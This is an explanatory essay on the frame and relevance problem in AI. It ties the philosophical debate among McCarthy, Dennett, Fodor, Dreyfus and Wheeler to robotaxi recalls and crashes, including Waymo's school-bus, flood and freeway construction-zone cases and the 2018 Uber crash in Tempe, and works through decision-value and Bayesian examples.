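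Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records an investigation that the regulator opened on 17 October 2025 after media reports. The investigation followed an incident in Georgia, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo gave the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

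School buses were therefore on the list of anticipated situations, and the software had a rule for stopping. The failure occurred because a second rule, "don't hold up a bus", took priority when it shouldn't have. In McCarthy's terms, this rule was a default that lacked a qualification for buses loading children. It had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, so a review of that rule alone might have found nothing wrong. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and recalled 3,067 vehicles. All of them had the new software by 17 November.

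Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, according to Axios, although some may have happened while the update was still rolling out. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video from 19 December in which a Waymo slows but doesn't fully stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it. By late January, the total in Austin was at least two dozen, including at least four since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

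At least one of the later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The designers had foreseen this situation well enough to prepare a question for it, and the agent made the error.

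In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the 2025 fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true, and the regulator has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

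#### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected potentially untraversable flood water and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood carried the car away, according to HeadTopics' *Waymo*, a Spanish-language summary of CNN's reporting.

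The software thus had a category for water too deep to drive through, but on faster roads it could slow down for such water instead of stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so the gap may have existed for four years before this flood exposed it. Waymo's interim remedy was to avoid driving in places and at times with a higher risk of flooding, and it was still working on a final remedy when it filed the recall.

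#### Construction zones on freeways

The causes of the freeway cases are more mixed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars didn't recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said these cars failed to recognise the zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

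Construction zones are a normal part of driving, and Waymo had certainly considered them. In Phoenix, its system failed to recognise a situation that was already listed, and no rule about construction zones can fix that. The Bay Area events may have had the same cause, or they may have been another case of wrong priorities, as with the school buses.

Waymo stopped freeway rides the next day. CSBN News (2026), a minor outlet relaying TechCrunch, listed the affected markets as San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Service began to return on 25 June with software meant to recognise the zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the cars when uncertain. But Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, and a few days later three more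 cars entered coned-off lanes. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company filed another recall for closed lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. AutoSpies' *Google Recalls Robotaxis Because They Can't Deal With Road Closures* adds that Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide.

#### CNN's investigation and the unlisted cases

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises an investigation that CNN published in June 2026. CNN looked beyond the recalls to government records, police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and social media videos, and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, obstructed emergency crews or drove into flooded streets. HeadTopics also lists running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Hardly any of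 these situations are unusual, and a learner driver's handbook covers most of them.

Waymo told CNN that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is a fair point, because complaints and videos can show that something happens but not how often. CNN also examined about 1,200 crashes that Waymo had reported since January 2025. According to HeadTopics, the cars were not at fault in most of them, and none of the crashes where they seemed to be at fault caused an injury classified as serious.

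Some incidents come closer to being situations that nobody listed in advance. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, citing the New York Times, reports that on 4 July 2026 at least two Waymos in San Francisco drove over exploding fireworks and one caught fire. The same month, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke. One of them had driven into an active emergency, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. It is not clear whether Zoox's software had no category for smoke, like the detector in *HomeLoop*, or had one and missed the smoke.

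The industry calls such moments edge cases. A federal regulator objected to the term in a July letter that Entrepreneur quotes: "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". The recall filings support the regulator, but they don't show that unlisted situations are unimportant. A company can describe a defect only in categories it has, so failures in unlisted situations are harder to find in its filings.

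### Limits, categories and tests

Some developers hope that large learned models will handle scenes nobody listed. Engineers who use established methods try, more modestly, to control which scenes the robot encounters and how many of them someone has examined.

The most direct response is to restrict the operational design domain, which is the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the robot is meant to work. Waymo did this after the flood and again after the construction-zone events. A restriction works at once and doesn't require anyone to understand the fault. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while the district's buses were running, but Waymo refused, according to CBS News.

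But a domain is one more list of conditions, and someone has to know whether they hold right now. CSBN News described the flood patch as "built on a lagging signal". Water can rise on a road before anyone issues a warning, and a car may already be on its way. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports two warnings for the area on the day of the San Antonio flood, but they could have kept the car away only if they came early enough and Waymo had connected them to its dispatching. Restricting the domain also doesn't determine how the robot behaves inside it. Any city robotaxi's domain has to include ordinary streets in clear weather, and school buses run there.

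ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken and the system's design is simply not adequate to the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Keep it that way | Redesign, or exclude from the domain |
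| **Unknown** | Harmless until something changes | Search for these by testing and driving |

The developers try to shrink both groups of hazardous scenarios by fixing the known ones and identifying unknown ones. They then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

This is a sensible way to organise the work, but nobody can count the scenarios in the bottom row. Methods such as Good-Turing can estimate how often new ones will appear, with the weaknesses described above. The school-bus case also shows that a scenario's place in the table may no longer hold after a new software release. Before August 2025, waiting for a school bus was apparently a known scenario that the cars handled without this fault. Then a change to a different part of the software made it hazardous, and Waymo says its engineers identified the cause in October.

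Developers can respond by testing each release on a large set of scenarios, in simulation or on a closed track. With careful selection, they need far fewer than the billion possible scenes. Any two of the thirty conditions can be set in four ways: both present, neither present, or only one or the other. Eight well-chosen scenes are enough to include all four settings for every one of the 435 pairs, because each scene tests many pairs at once. However, a typical scene of this kind contains about half of the thirty conditions, unlike any real street, and if the car fails, it's hard to tell which pair was responsible. The tests can also miss faults that occur only when three conditions coincide.

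A passed test shows only that the car handled that version of the scene. Waymo wrote in its school-bus filing that it deployed the fix after "successful validation", but cars with the fix still passed buses. The tests may have lacked the right buses, streets or lighting. They may also have examined the driving software when the error lay elsewhere, as with the remote agent in January. Nobody can write a test for a condition that isn't on the list, although random variation in a simulator sometimes produces a scene its designers hadn't imagined.

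### Fewer crashes than human drivers

The available comparisons suggest that robotaxis crash less often than people do. Waymo reports that its cars, on trips without a human driver, have 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human benchmarks for surface streets. HeadTopics mentions a peer-reviewed study suggesting that Waymo's cars had avoided more than 500 injury crashes over 170 million miles.

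Waymo has an interest in the result, so the most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. The institute found that Waymo's cars had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget. This figure covers crashes in general, while the other covers only those with serious injuries, but both favor Waymo, and it would take a large error to reverse them.

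Driving records are weaker evidence about the rarest outcomes. Koopman told ABC15 that we may not know whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers until they have driven a billion miles. That many miles could be necessary because deaths are so rare. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about two per 170 million. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would still have about a 13% chance of driving 170 million miles without a death. Over a billion miles, such a fleet would have about 12 deaths on average, and would be very unlikely to have none.

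The comparisons also leave out most of what the recalls were about. Waymo's benchmark covers surface streets, so it doesn't include freeway construction zones. The school-bus violations in the recall filing caused no collisions, so they don't count as crashes. If Waymo keeps its cars off the road in storms, the cars avoid some of the miles on which people crash most, and the comparison is fair only if the human benchmark leaves out those miles too.

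A low crash rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, five of them in rare and confusing scenes, and a robotaxi fleet has 35 over the same distance, all in such scenes. The fleet has 65% fewer crashes overall but seven times as many in the rare scenes. There is no evidence that Waymo's crashes are divided this way, but we can't rule it out from an overall crash rate.

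Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires rates for each kind of scene, and for school buses only some of the numbers exist. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week, and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. He was confident that the cars do better. But Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, and without knowing how often those drivers meet a stopped bus, nobody can work out which is more likely to pass one.

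## Finding the relevant facts before time runs out

Even a robot with a complete list of situations would have to find the applicable entry in time to act. This relevance problem has two parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the epistemological and the computational problem. The first is what makes a stored fact relevant to the robot's current decision. The second is how the robot can find the relevant facts without going through all the rest. The two need separate answers, because a fast search doesn't help if the robot can't tell which facts are relevant.

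In his *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy proposed finding another name for the wider problem to keep it separate from the one he had named. He also objected to Dennett's remark that a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff despite its knowledge of cliffs and gravity. McCarthy answered that an encyclopedia containing only knowledge won't even walk, because it also needs a mechanism that reasons from the knowledge to an action. He admitted that no general mechanism of this kind existed yet.

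A fact is relevant to a decision if taking it into account would change which action is best. For R1, the robot that pulled its battery out of a room along with a bomb, the bomb's position was relevant and the colour of the walls wasn't. But a robot can't use this definition to pick out the relevant facts, because it would have to examine every fact first, as R2D1 did. According to Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, the philosophers Horgan and Tienson made a similar point about retrieving items from memory.

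Testing facts one at a time would also miss those that matter only in combination. A wet hallway floor may be harmless when nobody is home, and a visitor on crutches is in no danger on a dry floor, but a robot that mops just before the visitor arrives could cause a fall. To check every pair of facts, a robot with 10,000 stored facts would have to consider about 50 million pairs.

### How the task changes what matters

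Whether a fact is relevant depends on the robot's task, so nobody can mark facts as relevant once and for all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a tea robot that takes a cup out of the cupboard. The robot can now fill the cup, and the patch of shelf where the cup stood is bare. The movement has the same physical effects whatever the task, but only the access to the cup matters if the robot is making tea, while the bare shelf matters more if it is cleaning the cupboard.

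A designer could write a separate list of relevant facts for each task, which works if the robot has few tasks and always knows which one it is doing. But the list for making tea depends on why someone wants the tea. If it is for a small child, the temperature of the tea and the weight of the cup matter. If a guest thinks the cup belonged to her grandmother, the maker's mark on the base matters, even though it has nothing to do with tea.

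### Fodor's argument that anything could be relevant

Fodor, who invented the fridgeon, thought that no list could be long enough. He began by contrasting perception with thought. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), he gives the example of a trusted friend jabbing a finger towards your eye. You blink, even though you are certain that the friend would never hurt you. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal even after you have measured them.

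Fodor concluded that perception is "encapsulated", meaning that it can use only a limited part of what a person knows. He compared an encapsulated system to a special-purpose computer with its own small database. Such a system hardly has to work out which facts are relevant, because its design limits what it can consult. This limit makes it fast, but also means it sometimes responds wrongly, as when a person blinks at a friend's approaching finger despite knowing that the friend won't poke them in the eye.

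According to Fodor, thinking has no such limit. Any fact might bear on a decision, just as evidence for a scientific theory can come from any field. His clearest example is analogy, which uses knowledge from one area to solve a problem in another that seemed unrelated. Even a decision about taking an umbrella can depend on whether you lent it to a neighbour, or on whether today's wedding has moved indoors. Fodor called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Wheeler takes the question to be how a robot could ever be completely confident that it hadn't overlooked something important. Fodor concluded that thinking, in general, probably isn't computation.

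That conclusion assumes that a system able to use any fact must search through every fact. Shanahan and Baars (2005) reject this assumption in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*. A computer that keeps its data in a sorted tree can find one item among a billion in about 30 comparisons. If R1 had used an index of this kind to look up every stored fact about the wagon before pulling it, it would have found the bomb among them.

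A robot needs a way to choose which facts to look up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can instantly list every page containing "banana" and "mandolin", but it can't work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to search for. A robot could start from the objects in its plan and follow the links between stored facts. The bomb is one link from the wagon, and the pitcher that has snagged the lamp's cord is two links from the lamp. But if each object is linked to ten others, two links lead to 100 objects and six lead to a million, so the robot needs a rule for when to stop. Checking only objects within two or three physical connections would probably prevent many household accidents, but it wouldn't find the umbrella at the neighbour's house.

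Stored facts also differ from their consequences, and the blog Conscious Entities objects that the consequences go on forever. For example, if the wagon's wheels turn fewer times than the room has walls, they also turn fewer times than the number of walls plus one, plus two, and so on. Shanahan and Baars set this issue aside because people miss many consequences of what they believe and still pick out relevant facts. The issue is harder to set aside for robots, since R1's fatal mistake was to miss a consequence.

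Several critics reply that Fodor sets the standard too high. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker complains that Fodor measures common sense against what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* similarly argues that Fodor relies on a norm of rationality that nothing could satisfy. Pinker is right that a robot making tea doesn't have to reason like the whole of science, and it doesn't need complete confidence either. But it still needs to find the relevant facts most of the time, and lowering the standard doesn't give it a method for doing so.

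### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, argued that a robot can't find the relevant facts by first recognising its context and then looking up what matters there, because recognising each context requires a broader one. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Dreyfus considers a program that has to identify two dots in a picture as eyes. To do so, it must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must pick out the shape and hair from the shadows and highlights, and for that it needs a broader context in which it can expect faces, such as a scene in a home. But it has to recognise the home by its relevant features too, attending to the people and not to the clouds, and for that it needs a still broader context.

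Wheeler traces this regress to the data such programs start with. A camera produces brightness values that have no meaning of their own, so the program needs a rule for interpreting them in a kitchen. That rule doesn't specify when it applies, so the program needs another rule for that.

McCarthy's note suggests a way out, although he was discussing logic. In a well-known dialogue, a tortoise demands that Achilles justify a step of reasoning, then justify the justification, and so on without end. McCarthy thought Achilles should have added that he reasons this way because he is built this way. Every working robot must end the regress of contexts in the same manner, by reacting at some level without consulting a further rule.

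This works well if the designers know the context in advance. A chess program never has to work out that it is playing chess. But the robot then can't check whether the context its designers built in applies. A robotaxi that drove onto a film set might go on treating the actors as pedestrians and the fake traffic lights as real ones. Dreyfus's argument shows that machines can't respond to context using only rules for recognising it, but not that they can't respond to context at all.

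### Sleeping dogs, scripts and good-enough choices

Drew McDermott, one of the two researchers behind the Yale shooting problem, used the name "sleeping dog strategy" for how most symbolic AI programs cope in practice. Like STRIPS, such a program updates only the entries for things it treats as changed and leaves the rest alone.

The strategy largely solves the computational problem of updating, but it gives the robot no way to tell whether it has updated everything it should. The tea robot would still miss the spoon in the cup. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDermott's defence was that people also fail to foresee consequences they could have worked out, as novice chess players often do. This defence is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and the robot can discover them. A robot that finds no spoon in the cupboard can look elsewhere, but R1 couldn't try again after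 the bomb exploded.

Another approach is to store descriptions of typical situations. Marvin Minsky called these descriptions frames, in a different sense from the "frame problem", and Roger Schank called them scripts. With a script for making tea, a robot might assume that the cups are empty and the counter is level, and check only whether the kettle has water. It can ignore nearly everything else because the designer has already decided what deserves attention.

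Dennett grants that such systems do well while the world fits their stereotypes, or variations that the designers anticipated. When it doesn't, they typically can't recover from their first misreading. He compares them to insects, such as the Sphex wasp, which repeatedly checks its burrow until it collapses. Designers can add a provision for each failure, but Dennett calls each addition a bet on which patterns will recur. The software updates after Waymo's recalls were bets of this kind.

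Dennett also proposed a test. A robot making a midnight snack should be surprised if the mayonnaise turns out to be concrete, or if someone has glued the beer glass to the shelf. A robot with a script can pass this test, because the script includes expectations that events can violate. But it can't work out what to do next from the script alone. A person who finds the glass glued down will take another one or drink from the bottle, because they understand what glasses are for. Fodor dismissed scripts, frames and similar devices as "jumped-up habits".

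The robot must also choose the right script, which brings back Dreyfus's regress. In *HomeLoop*, the models that shut off the stove before looking behaved much like a robot whose only script is for fires.

McCarthy explained brittleness in similar terms. Builders make a program perform well in a narrow domain by specialising it, and it works because they have debugged the particular collection of facts it uses. Adding another true fact can then make the program draw false conclusions, so a robot that relies on it can perform worse when given more knowledge.

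The economist Herbert Simon offered a more general reply in the 1950s, known as bounded rationality. People have limited time and memory, so they settle for a good enough choice instead of looking for the best one. On this view, R1D1's endless deductions look like a design error. Fodor answered that human limits may justify stopping the search at some point, but we can't work out the right point from those limits.

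Wheeler turned this answer into a dilemma. If a shortcut applies only in certain situations, the robot has to recognise those situations, and the relevance problem returns. If it applies everywhere, there is no reason to expect it to discard irrelevant facts and keep relevant ones. One of the shortcuts he lists is to ignore any feature that the options share. This rule is sound. The colour of the walls, for example, can't affect the choice because it stays the same whether or not R1 pulls the wagon. But the robot has to know that the options share the feature, and R1D1 learned this about the walls by proving it while the bomb's timer was running.

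### When more thinking is worth the delay

Bounded rationality can say more about when to stop than Fodor's answer suggests. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, treated thinking as something that an agent can choose to do, with benefits and costs like any other action. Shanahan and Baars mention their work among the practical techniques for coping with computations that would take too long to finish. The central quantity is the value of a computation:

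value of a computation = expected value of the action chosen after it − expected value of the action chosen without it − cost of the delay

If the value is positive, the agent should do the computation. If no available computation has a positive value, it should stop computing and act.

R1's wagon makes a simple example. Suppose that pulling out the wagon is worth 80 if the bomb stays behind and −100 if the bomb comes too, and that doing nothing is worth 0. R1 hasn't yet worked out what will happen to the bomb, and it gives a probability of 0.1 to the bad outcome. Pulling without further thought is worth

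0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−100) = 62

Now suppose R1 can run a check that always gives the right answer. With probability 0.9 the check shows that pulling is safe, and R1 pulls and gets 80. With probability 0.1 it shows that the bomb would come too, and R1 leaves the wagon alone and gets 0. The expected value is

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72

The check is therefore worth 10 before accounting for the delay. If each second of delay reduces that value by 2, R1 should run the check only if it takes less than 5 seconds. A three-second check leaves R1 better off by 4, and an eight-second check leaves it worse off by 6.

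All of the gain comes from the cases in which the check changes what R1 does. It prevents a loss of 100 with probability 0.1, which makes 10. Working out the colour of the walls could never change the decision, so it has no benefit and only costs time. The calculation thus turns relevance into a matter of degree, and it shows that the right amount of thinking depends on how uncertain the decision is:

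| Chance that the bomb comes too | Best choice without checking | Value with a perfect check | Longest check worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Pull, worth 79.82 | 79.92 | 0.05 seconds |
| 10% | Pull, worth 62 | 72 | 5 seconds |
| 40% | Pull, worth 8 | 48 | 20 seconds |
| 50% | Do nothing, worth 0 | 40 | 20 seconds |
| 90% | Do nothing, worth 0 | 8 | 4 seconds |

Checking is most useful when the choice is close. R1 should act quickly if it is already nearly sure that pulling is safe, or nearly sure that it isn't.

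Real checks are sometimes wrong, which can greatly reduce their value. Suppose the chance of the bad outcome is 10% again, and the check detects it 80% of the time but raises a false alarm in 10% of the safe cases. The detections add 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 to the check's value, and the false alarms subtract 0.9 × 0.1 × 80 = 7.2 because they make R1 leave its battery behind unnecessarily. The check is then worth only 0.8, so R1 should skip it if it takes longer than 0.4 seconds.

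The steady penalty of 2 per second is also a simplification. Waiting beside a time bomb does almost no harm until the bomb explodes and destroys the robot. A robot that knew how long it had could use nearly all of that time to think.

#### Choosing what to check

R1 can do this calculation only after somebody has singled out the bomb. The probability of 0.1 applies to that one danger, and a robot that had never considered the danger would have no probability to use. Suppose R1 has 1,000 possible checks and needs a hundredth of a second to estimate the value of each. Estimating them all takes 10 seconds and loses 20, which is twice what the best check can gain. R2D1 had the same problem. R1 could first estimate whether the estimating is worthwhile, but that takes time as well.

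A quick filter reduces the number of facts R1 has to examine closely. Shanahan and Baars describe a program called MAC/FAC ("many are called, few are chosen"), which looks for analogies in a large memory. It first applies a crude test that needs little computation, then carefully compares only the few items that pass. R1 might filter 10,000 stored facts in one second, keep 20, and examine those for a tenth of a second each. That takes 3 seconds, for a loss of 6. If the filter always keeps the fact about the bomb, R1 gains 10, which leaves it ahead by 4. If the filter keeps that fact only 60% of the time, the expected gain falls to 6 and R1 breaks even.

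This partly answers Fodor, because engineers can measure how often a filter keeps the facts that matter and adjust the boundary accordingly. But they can only measure this on cases they already have, so they don't know whether the filter would work 60% of the time or never on a kind of danger missing from those cases.

### Robots that look instead of remembering

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks began building robots that avoid much of this by storing very little. They consist of layers that each link sensors to movement. In a typical design, the lowest layer steers away from nearby objects, the next makes the robot wander, and a higher one heads for distant places. All the layers run at once, and higher layers can override lower ones. No central part of the robot collects the readings into a world model and plans from it. Wheeler explains that detailed models take a lot of computation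 to build and keep up to date, so the robot repeatedly senses its surroundings instead.

If someone moves a chair, such a robot has no stored position to correct. It also avoids the contradiction of proving that a cup is on the table and then finding the table empty. But it can't see what is behind a cupboard door or what will happen next. In R1's place, it would have no outdated facts about the bomb, but it would also have no basis for predicting that the bomb would come out with the wagon.

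Wheeler defends this style of design, called situated robotics, with a robot that Barbara Webb modelled on a female cricket. The cricket finds a mate by walking towards his song. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, so she turns that way. Two nerve cells between her ears and legs respond only to the rhythm of the male's song, so other sounds don't produce the right movement. She never has to decide which of the sounds around her is relevant. Wheeler argues that her context is built into the mechanism, so Dreyfus's regress doesn't begin.

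Situated robots can also use some internal representation. Another of Wheeler's examples, a robot built by Franceschini and colleagues, steers towards a light while avoiding obstacles. As it moves, it makes a temporary map of the directions where it detects edges. It uses this map and the direction of the light to choose its next heading, then starts a new map. It never works out an obstacle's shape or its position in the room, because it only needs the directions to avoid.

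Dreyfus had some sympathy with this work, but he said that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". He argued that they respond to fixed features of their surroundings, not to context or to changes in what a feature means. For example, a mechanism that responds only to rhythm would presumably lead the cricket to a loudspeaker playing a recording of the song. Dennett's complaint about scripts applies here too, since the behaviour is sensible only while the world matches the assumptions built into the design.

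Wheeler accepts part of this objection and divides the problem in two. He thinks special-purpose mechanisms can explain how the cricket and the light-seeking robot act sensibly within one context, but not how a system switches between contexts when nobody can say in advance how many there will be. For switching, he suggests systems whose parts continually change how the other parts work, so that the whole network can reorganise itself for a new situation. His example is the GasNet, an artificial neural network in which simulated gases spread and alter how the units respond.

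The evidence for this suggestion is still thin, and Wheeler calls it "far from decisive". The GasNets he describes controlled robots in simple tasks, such as homing in on a target and telling objects apart. Their performance shows that a small network can behave in complicated ways, but the robots didn't have to notice that their task had changed. Wheeler tells Dreyfus that scientists won't abandon their approach until someone offers a mechanism that could replace it, and by that standard Wheeler's own account of switching contexts is still a proposal.

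### Many specialists working at once

Shanahan and Baars blame the design of Dennett's robots, which work through a long list of implications one at a time. They propose running many specialist processes in parallel, each of which detects one kind of thing. The processes compete for access to a shared "global workspace", which broadcasts the winner's information to all of them. They can then respond to it, and the competition starts again. For example, when someone sees an elephant in an inkblot, a process that is always checking for elephant shapes becomes active and puts its result forward. The person doesn't have to consider in turn whether the blot is a face, a butterfly or an elephant.

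To make this work in a computer, Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could score its own relevance, and the highest score would win. In R1's case, a process that specializes in objects resting on other objects might respond to the plan to pull the wagon, win, and broadcast that the bomb will come too, so R1 wouldn't have to search for that fact.

The brain evidence they cite supports part of this account. In one experiment, words that people saw without becoming conscious of them activated only the brain areas that process written words. When people saw the same words consciously, widespread areas became active. This fits the idea that the brain broadcasts some information widely, but it doesn't show whether or how the brain selects relevant information.

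Conscious Entities raises two objections. The design saves time, but it may need an indefinitely large number of specialists. If there is one for everything, many will be active at any moment, and the warning about the bomb may be lost among reports about how often the wheels turn. Scoring computations by their value would filter out the wheel reports, which would score zero because they can't change the decision. False alarms about serious dangers are harder to filter out. If 10,000 specialists each raise one 0.1% of the time, about ten false alarms will be active at any moment. The warning about the bomb has to outscore them all, and running the specialists in parallel doesn't make their scores more accurate.

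Retrieving analogies from memory may not save enough time either. Shanahan and Baars examine ARCS, a program that does this. In the worst case, on a computer that does one step at a time, its running time grows with the square of the number of stored candidates, so doubling their number quadruples the time. They expect parallel hardware to help, but concede that the published tests, which used a comparatively small memory, give their argument only modest support.

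Specialists that respond only to what is happening now also can't respond to what an action will cause. *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (Shanahan, 2006) added internal trials of actions, which would let the specialists respond to a predicted scene. In R1's case, the simulation would have to include the bomb, and a specialist would have to respond to it. Designers could use fewer specialists by making some very general, such as one that responds whenever something moves that the robot didn't intend to move. Without a good simulation, that specialist would have responded to the bomb only after the wagon had started rolling.

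## How a robot misreads a scene from its sensors

The methods for finding relevant facts all start from a description, such as "the bomb is on the wagon". A robot has to produce that description from sensor readings, usually in stages. Each stage passes a short summary to the next and discards the rest, so a later stage often can't correct a mistake because the evidence against it is gone.

### One pedestrian, five stages

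Suppose a car is driving at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, when a woman steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead. The car has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses.

The software first detects objects by grouping neighbouring reflections, then passes on each object's position and size. It discards the reflections that it attributes to the road surface, rain or noise.

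The robot's classifier then gives the object a label, such as "pedestrian". The robot uses the label to predict how the object will move, but the label leaves out details such as whether a pedestrian is looking at her phone. Many systems also discard the second most likely label at this point.

Tracking links successive detections of the same object to work out its speed and heading, which takes time. Suppose the lidar measures the woman's position ten times a second, with an error of about 10 cm. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she moves 14 cm between readings, which is about as large as the combined error of two readings. The first estimate of her speed could therefore be anything from standing still to jogging. Comparing readings a full second apart cuts the error to a tenth of that. If the tracker loses her and has to start again, its speed estimate is as rough as it was at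 first.

The prediction system extends the track into a few possible paths, usually by combining the object's measured movement with a goal based on its label, such as following the lane if it is labelled a car. Finally, the planner compares these paths with the robot car's route and chooses a manoeuvre. It largely ignores any object whose predicted path stays clear of that route.

The car keeps moving while all this happens. If the five stages and the brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers 10 metres before it starts to slow down. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 29 metres, so the car stops 21 metres short of the woman. If the software waits one more second for a steadier track, the car stops about a metre short of her.

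### When the true explanation is not on the list

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief when new evidence arrives:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis, such as "this object is a vehicle", and D is a sensor reading. P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the reading. P(D|H), the likelihood, is how probable the reading would be if the hypothesis were true. P(D), the total evidence, is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses. Dividing by P(D), or normalising, makes the updated probabilities, called posteriors, add up to 1.

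Suppose the software considers only "vehicle" and "bicycle", each with a prior of 0.5, and the object is a person on foot. The reading fits both hypotheses badly, with likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01:

vehicle: 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010

bicycle: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

total evidence: 0.015

The posteriors are 0.010/0.015 = 0.67 for a vehicle and 0.33 for a bicycle. Likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4 would have given the same posteriors. The only sign of trouble is the total evidence, which is 0.015 instead of 0.6, and a system that passes on only the posteriors discards it.

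More data makes this worse. After five independent readings like the first, the probability of "vehicle" rises to 0.97, because the software compares the two wrong hypotheses only with each other.

Adding the right hypothesis solves the problem quickly, even if the hypothesis initially seems unlikely. If "pedestrian" has a prior of 0.01 and each reading has a likelihood of 0.3 under it, three such readings raise its probability to 0.98. If the prior were zero, the probability would stay at zero after any number of readings.

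An alarm for low total evidence is harder to build than this example suggests, because a detailed camera image has a tiny probability under every hypothesis, including the correct one. Engineers first need to know what total is normal for familiar scenes. They can also add a catch-all label such as "other", so that the software doesn't have to force a strange object into a familiar class. But the software uses the label to predict where an object will go next, and "other" provides no basis for that prediction.

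Murray Shanahan worked out a logical version of this process for robots. The robot explains its sensor data by hypothesising objects and their locations and shapes, and treats noise as an uncertain outcome. This lets it infer objects that nobody told it about. For example, if it bumps into something in an empty part of its map, it can suppose there is an obstacle there. But it can suppose only the kinds of things its theory can describe.

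### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo being tested by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

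The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was nearly 110 metres away. She was walking from the car's left towards its lane. The software interpreted her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
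| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

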